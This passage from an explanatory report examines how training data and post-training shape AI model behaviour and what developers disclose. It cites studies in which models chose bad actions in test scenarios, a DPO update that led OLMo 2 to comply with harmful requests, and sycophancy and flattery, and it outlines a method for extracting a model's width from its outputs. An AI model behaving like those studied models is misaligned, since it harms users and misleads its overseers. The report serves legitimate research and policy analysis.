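| Further training on unrelated text | Still little knowledge | Knowledge returns quickly |
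| A passage containing the answer | Uses the passage | Often fails to use it |

Further training on the missing subject also restored far less in the filtered models, even after about 300 million tokens. Outsiders can seldom retrain a closed model, although OpenAI did sell fine-tuning of GPT-3.5, but they can supply a passage in a prompt. If a model responds that it has no information about a politician but can discuss an article about them normally, it is more likely that the model lacks the information. The test might work less well on ordinary refusals, because an assistant trained to decline questions about someone might still summarise an article about them. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were not chat assistants, and the post-training scrambled their processing of a subject instead of teaching them to decline.

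Filtering may also work differently for conduct than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into harmful answers. They suspect that filtering can remove precise facts because few documents contain them, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on particular facts. If they are right, outsiders couldn't reliably predict how a model behaves from knowing that its developer had filtered out examples of a certain kind of conduct.

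### Adding and removing text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model behaves worse because its training text contains many stories and articles about AI systems behaving badly. They compared four models, again with 6.9 billion weights, and used the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as the starting point for the baseline. For one model they removed most text about AI, which affected 9.3 per cent of pretraining documents. For two others they kept that text and added a set of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the training tokens, in which AI systems behaved badly in one set and well in the other.

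The test contained 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad choice for an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues wrote the added documents to match 2,671 of these scenarios, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario, and wrote none for the rest. Before any post-training, the models made the bad choice at these rates:

| Model | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
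|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45 to 9 per cent alone could mean that the model had learned the answers to a test it had in effect already seen. The fall from 40 to 6 per cent on the other scenarios makes this less likely, though a language model wrote all of them in the same format. The text about bad conduct had much less effect, and none on scenarios without matching documents. The results concern a choice between two written options, so they don't show how a model would act over a long task.

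Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, on about 2 million example conversations followed by 270,000 preference pairs. When the system prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made the bad choice 34 per cent of the time on the matching scenarios, compared with 9 per cent for the model pretrained on text about good conduct. So pretraining text can influence an assistant even after substantial later training.

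The model trained on more text about bad conduct ended up better behaved than the one trained on unfiltered data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. Whatever the reason, anyone who knew only the pretraining data would have predicted the opposite result. Explaining an assistant's behaviour from its pretraining data therefore also requires knowing how post-training affects what the model learned from that data.

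### Why public data may not be enough

Training runs that use the same data and recipe still produce different models if their seeds differ. The seed is a number that usually determines the random starting weights and the random order of the training examples. A small difference between two models may therefore have no cause in the data. OpenAI pointed to differences between training runs when users called GPT-4 lazy.

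If the results of repeated runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of

σ√2,

even when the data has no effect. Tice and colleagues' error bars reflect eight ways of wording the questions, so they do not capture this variation, and each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, which makes repetition expensive. The fall from 45 to 9 per cent is probably too large to be an accident of the seed. The rise from 45 to 51 could be one.

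A cause can also be in the data but invisible to anyone reading it. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text, even though the text is unrelated to the trait. Even sequences of numbers can pass on a preference. Someone searching the documents for mentions of the trait would find none. They would have a better chance of finding the cause if they knew which model wrote each document, because the effect depends partly on how compatible the two models are. This is a particular problem for models such as OLMo 3, whose fine-tuning data includes text from several GPT models.

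### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Xiao and Aranguri (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. Their method ranks training examples by their effect on a model's internal activity instead of by what they mention. They studied the version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights, whose public preference data consists of 378,341 pairs of answers. They compared the checkpoints before and after DPO and found an unplanned change. Under one harmless-looking condition, the DPO model complied with some harmful requests that the SFT model had almost always refused.

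To find the pairs responsible, they ran text through the SFT model and averaged its activity over each answer. For a training pair d, the direction in which the pair pushes the model is

v(d) = a(preferred answer) − a(rejected answer),

where a is the average activity. The direction of the unwanted change is

b = a(harmful answer) − a(refusal),

averaged over 150 prompts that showed the behaviour. Each pair's score is the cosine of the angle between v(d) and b, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways. Yang and colleagues had scored training data for sycophancy in a similar way, but did not retrain the models to check the result.

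Xiao and Aranguri took the 30,000 highest-scoring preference pairs, about 8 per cent of the data, and either removed them or swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then repeated the DPO training from the SFT checkpoint. With the original data, the rate of harmful answers was 7.63 per cent.

| How they chose the 30,000 pairs | After removing them | After swapping the answers |
|---|---|---|
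| Internal direction | 2.86% | 1.66% |
| Estimated effect on the weights | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Another model's ratings of harmfulness | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| At random | 6.67% | 4.96% |

OpenAI's accounts of flattery and goblins don't include this kind of experiment. The highest-scoring pairs are also a plausible cause. In many of them, the request was harmful and the preferred answer complied while the rejected one refused, apparently because the automatic grader had made a mistake.

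Swapping random pairs lowered the rate from 7.63 to 4.96 per cent without targeting anything, so the fair comparison for the 1.66 per cent reached by targeted swapping is with 4.96, not 7.63. Removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs gave rates of 6.78, 8.18 and 6.67 per cent, which gives a rough idea of how much retraining alone changes the result. If removing so little random data has no real effect, these three runs and the original have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and two single runs would typically differ by about 1 point. The drop from 7.63 to 2.86 is far larger than that, but the advantage of the internal direction over another model's ratings, 2.86 against 3.61, is smaller.

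When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, the ratings did better than the internal direction, with a rate of 3.48 per cent against 5.13. The internal direction's clearest advantage was its price, about $30 to rank all the pairs compared with $500 for the ratings. No method brought the rate down to the SFT model's near-zero level, so other pairs must also have contributed.

The method can also reveal changes that nobody was looking for. Xiao and Aranguri took a sample of real user prompts, compared the shifts in the model's answers with a sample of training pairs, and grouped the ones that matched. One group linked training pairs to a new tendency to put section titles in bold, and another linked them to longer replies to greetings. People still had to read the groups and decide what they meant.

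The preferred and rejected answers came from 20 language models, and some of these, including GPT-4o, had written a disproportionate share of the suspect answers. When Xiao and Aranguri removed every pair from the four most over-represented models, the harmful rate fell to 2.33 per cent. They do not report removing four randomly chosen models for comparison, so part of that drop may have come from having less data. They studied only one behaviour in one family of models, because testing a cause this way requires the post-training data, the training code and the checkpoint from before the change, and they knew of no other recent, competitive open family that published all three.

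## What developers disclose, and which explanations that can test

Developers of closed models do not publish the data, code and checkpoints that Xiao and Aranguri used to test a possible cause. The developers' disclosures can still rule out some explanations, and two laws now require them to summarise their training data.

### What is public now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. For the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies, which averaged 40.69 points. Scores were much higher for release documents than for training data:

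| Share of points | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 25% | 33% | 8% | 0% | 31% |
| Size, contents and availability of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Model size, architecture and origins | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Rules for the model's behaviour, including system prompts | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 67% |
| Release, including versions and change logs | 75% | 88% | 63% | 50% | 69% |

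About half the companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed the stages of training and the aim of each, so an outsider may know that a model went through reinforcement learning without knowing what the training rewarded. All 13 companies published a change log, but six, including Meta and xAI, had no public protocol for naming and retiring versions.

The average fell from 58 the year before, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 questions, kept only nine unchanged and made several stricter. They also added xAI and Midjourney, which share the lowest score of 14. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much computation it used for training, which it had published in 2024, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. The scores cover models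 current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, so they may not describe what companies publish about newer ones.

System cards published in 2026 mostly report test results. Anthropic's cards cover the model's abilities, its potential for misuse, its conduct in automated audits and its awareness of being tested, and the card for Claude Opus 5 adds results from monitoring the model at work. Such cards can show that a new version behaves differently, and sometimes what happens inside the model, but they are much less useful for identifying the training decision responsible. Wan and colleagues found that model cards and technical reports generally leave out essential information about the model itself.

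The OLMo 3 release includes the weights, the training data, the recipe and checkpoints from successive stages, but not the model's answers from the last round of reinforcement learning, when its sycophancy rose. Few releases include nearly as much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of 16 notable open releases comes with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI calls for. A Swiss public consortium, however, has released a model's weights, data and training code.

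### The European summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in. The requirement also applies to open models and covers every stage of training, from pretraining to post-training.

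| Part of the form | What the provider must state | What it can keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | The exact amount and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | The name of each one above 3 per cent of the public data of its type | The names of smaller ones |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for what type of content | The rightsholders' names |
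| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones, if publicly known | Other names, if it describes the contents |
| Scraped websites | The crawlers, their behaviour, the dates, and the top 10 per cent of domains by volume | The other domains and the individual pages |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' interactions, and from which services | What users wrote |
| Synthetic data | The models that produced it | The text itself |
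| Processing | Measures on copyright opt-outs and illegal content | How it selected data to improve the model |

Smaller companies only have to list 5 per cent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The form also has fields for the languages in the data and the latest date of collection.

The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Providers of models already on the market then, such as GPT-4o, have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*, the 2026 agreement to amend the Act did not change that enforcement date.

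The summary could help with some of the earlier cases. If one had existed for GPT-4, Walker and Timoneda's readers could have seen from the collection date whether the model could have learned from the abortion debate of 2022. For GPT-5.5, the entry on synthetic data would probably have shown that the model learned from other models' answers, but not that those answers mentioned goblins.

The form would have been little use in other cases. Its section on processing explicitly leaves out selecting data to improve ability, which is the purpose of OpenAI's rule about chess players' ratings. The provider must outline how it chose parts of a large public dataset, but a collection of chess games would hardly reach the 3 per cent needed to count as large. For GPT-4o's flattery, the form would record that OpenAI trained on users' interactions, but the answer could have been "yes" both before and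 after OpenAI added the new reward signal.

Comparing the summaries of two versions can also miss large differences in their training data. Versions trained on 2 billion and 9 trillion tokens would both fall in the middle range, and one summary may cover several versions if its contents are the same for each. A provider that trains a released model on additional data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is materially significant. Users may therefore notice new behaviour months before the summary changes.

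The Commission left out the exact mix of data to protect trade secrets. It names researchers among the people the summary should help, but the most detailed entries cover what a copyright holder would want, namely public datasets and scraped domains.

### California's AB 2013

California's training data law, AB 2013 (Civil Code section 3111), took effect on January 1, 2026. According to a court order quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), it requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post documentation about their training data, including a "high-level summary" of the datasets that addresses twelve topics. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists several topics, including the data's sources, when it was collected, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

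The statute also requires the developer to say whether it cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and why. This comes closer to covering filtering than anything in the European form. But a developer could truthfully answer that it removed harmful and low-quality text, and a user would still not know whether this removed most of what the model could have learned about a certain politician.

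xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. In Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company calls it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argues that training datasets are valuable because they are not public. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the suit relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that the ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

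In May, xAI asked the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit to overturn the refusal to block California's AI data disclosure law, calling the refusal "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), CAIDP expected a decision later in the year and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working to comply with the law. The outcome may affect other laws because, according to Lawfare, the court has to consider how strictly the First Amendment limits compulsory disclosure about AI.

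### What outsiders can recover on their own

Some details of a closed model can be worked out from its outputs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes how to find a model's width, the number of values it uses internally to represent the text at each position. Let g(x) be the list of h values that the model computes for a prompt x. It turns them into one score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary by

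z(x) = W g(x),

where W is a fixed table of l rows and h columns, and h is much smaller than l. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same h columns. If an outsider collects the scores for 5,000 prompts and finds that only 4,000 of the lists are independent of one another, the width is 4,000. Providers return at most a few log-probabilities per token, so the method first has to reconstruct the full list of scores from them.

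A model's width could help test whether a company has switched to a smaller model. Ordinary fine-tuning does not change the width, so a different width would mean a different network. An unchanged width is compatible with anything from no change to complete retraining.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, contains clues about languages. Many tokenizers are built by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text. If the first merges in a published list join pieces of English words, and pieces of Polish words come much later, the sample probably contained far more English than Polish. More precisely, if w(k) is the share of language k and n(k, a) is how often pair a occurs in text in that language, then choosing a over b implies

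Σ w(k) n(k, a) ≥ Σ w(k) n(k, b).

Thousands of such comparisons can narrow the shares considerably. But the developer may have built the tokenizer from a different mix of text than it used to train the model, and this method can't distinguish two versions that share a tokenizer. The language mix of pretraining also doesn't reveal the languages used in post-training, which were one of the main uncertainties about GPT-4's political answers.

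An outsider can also estimate when a model's knowledge ends by switching off web search and asking about events from successive months. If the model returns probabilities, the outsider can instead check which dated version of an often-edited web page it predicts best. This effective cutoff may differ between subjects and be earlier than the official one, since a recent web crawl still contains many old copies of pages. A later cutoff in the new model is evidence of newer training data, but that data may not have caused the change in behaviour.

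GPT-5 models, unlike GPT-4o, do not return log-probabilities. Withholding them makes it harder to extract a model's parameters, but it also takes away outsiders' cheapest way to notice that the model has changed.

### Which details test which explanations

Seven kinds of detail would help with the cases in different ways.

| Detail | Explanation it can test | Cases | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
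| Data summary | The new version learned from new sources or later text | GPT-4 on abortion | How much those sources affected the answers |
| Searchable training data | The habit or knowledge was common in the training text | "Delve"; chess | Whether the model learned it from that text |
| Filtering rules | The model lacks knowledge because the developer removed it | The missing politician | Whether post-training also taught it to decline |
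| Reward signals, with scores for saved answers | Training favoured the habit | Goblins; GPT-4o's flattery | Whether the habit would have appeared anyway |
| Checkpoints with weights | The behaviour or representation changed at a certain stage | "Black" and "white" in Llama; sycophancy | Which examples in that stage were responsible |
| Version log | The change began with an update to the model or the software around it | "Lazy" GPT-4; Claude Code | Which part of the update mattered, and any fault the company has missed |
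| System prompt | An instruction caused the behaviour | The word limit in Claude Code | Whether the model would do the same without it |

Neither law requires a developer to publish weights, checkpoints or reward signals. Even if a developer complied fully, outsiders therefore could not tell from the required disclosures whether the behaviour changed because the model detected a sensitive topic or because its representation of the group had changed.

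The version log and the system prompt reveal the least about how a company trains its models, but outsiders can use them to rule out several explanations quickly. If OpenAI had been publishing a dated record of every change to ChatGPT's system prompt in December 2023, users could have checked whether the wording had changed before testing theories that winter had affected the model. The version log would also have to include changes to the serving system, such as the one that worsened Claude's routing fault in August 2025.

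### Why developers withhold the rest

xAI cites competition in court as its reason for secrecy, and this is a serious concern because a rival could copy a well-chosen mix of data or rewards without paying for the experiments behind it. Wan and colleagues reply that secrecy is largely a choice, since IBM scored 95 and answered every question about data, computation and training methods. But IBM sells its models mainly to businesses, which want assurances about data, and it said one of them cost about $10 million. IBM's example does not show that OpenAI could publish its rewards without helping Google, though it is a better argument against withholding basic facts, such as the languages in the data.

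Opponents of xAI also question how much of this information belongs to the developer. CAIDP objects to xAI claiming trade-secret protection for material it obtained from other people. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes a brief supporting disclosure, argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems. Neither argument covers reward signals, which developers design themselves.

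Copyright gives developers another reason not to disclose their training data, because a list of sources can become evidence in a lawsuit. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Wan and colleagues think the lawsuits discourage openness about data, which suggests that voluntary disclosure is unlikely to improve much while the lawsuits continue. But explaining a behaviour seldom requires the titles of individual works. If a model knows little about a politician, for example, a developer could help outsiders test whether filtering is the reason by publishing how many documents mentioned the politician before and after the filter, without naming any of the documents.

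Companies also cite security and misuse as reasons to withhold details. An attacker could use the exact filtering rules for dangerous subjects to work out what information a model can still provide. But *Deep Ignorance* described its filter for biological threats in some detail, and Wan and colleagues found that eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how they protect their weights from theft. The concern is also weak for most of the habits in these cases. For example, it is hard to see how anyone could do harm with the reward that favoured goblins.

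Giving vetted researchers access could meet several of these objections. Under a confidentiality agreement, they could search the data and the saved rewards and publish only their conclusions. In the goblin case, that would have meant repeating OpenAI's audit of the reward signals. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had early access to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they used it to test the model's behaviour. The developer would probably still choose the researchers and what they could see, and readers would have to trust people who could not show their evidence. In Wan and colleagues' index, only Amazon and IBM disclosed how many outsiders have specialised access.

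Developers could also publish a summary at release and fuller details once rivals have little to gain from them. OpenAI's 2023 data choices for chess, for example, are probably worth little to a competitor now. But if the company withdraws the old model in the meantime, as happened with Grok 3, researchers can't test the details against it. Keeping old versions available to researchers until the details come out would avoid this. An archive of the old versions' answers to a fixed set of prompts would also help, but only with questions that someone had thought to ask.
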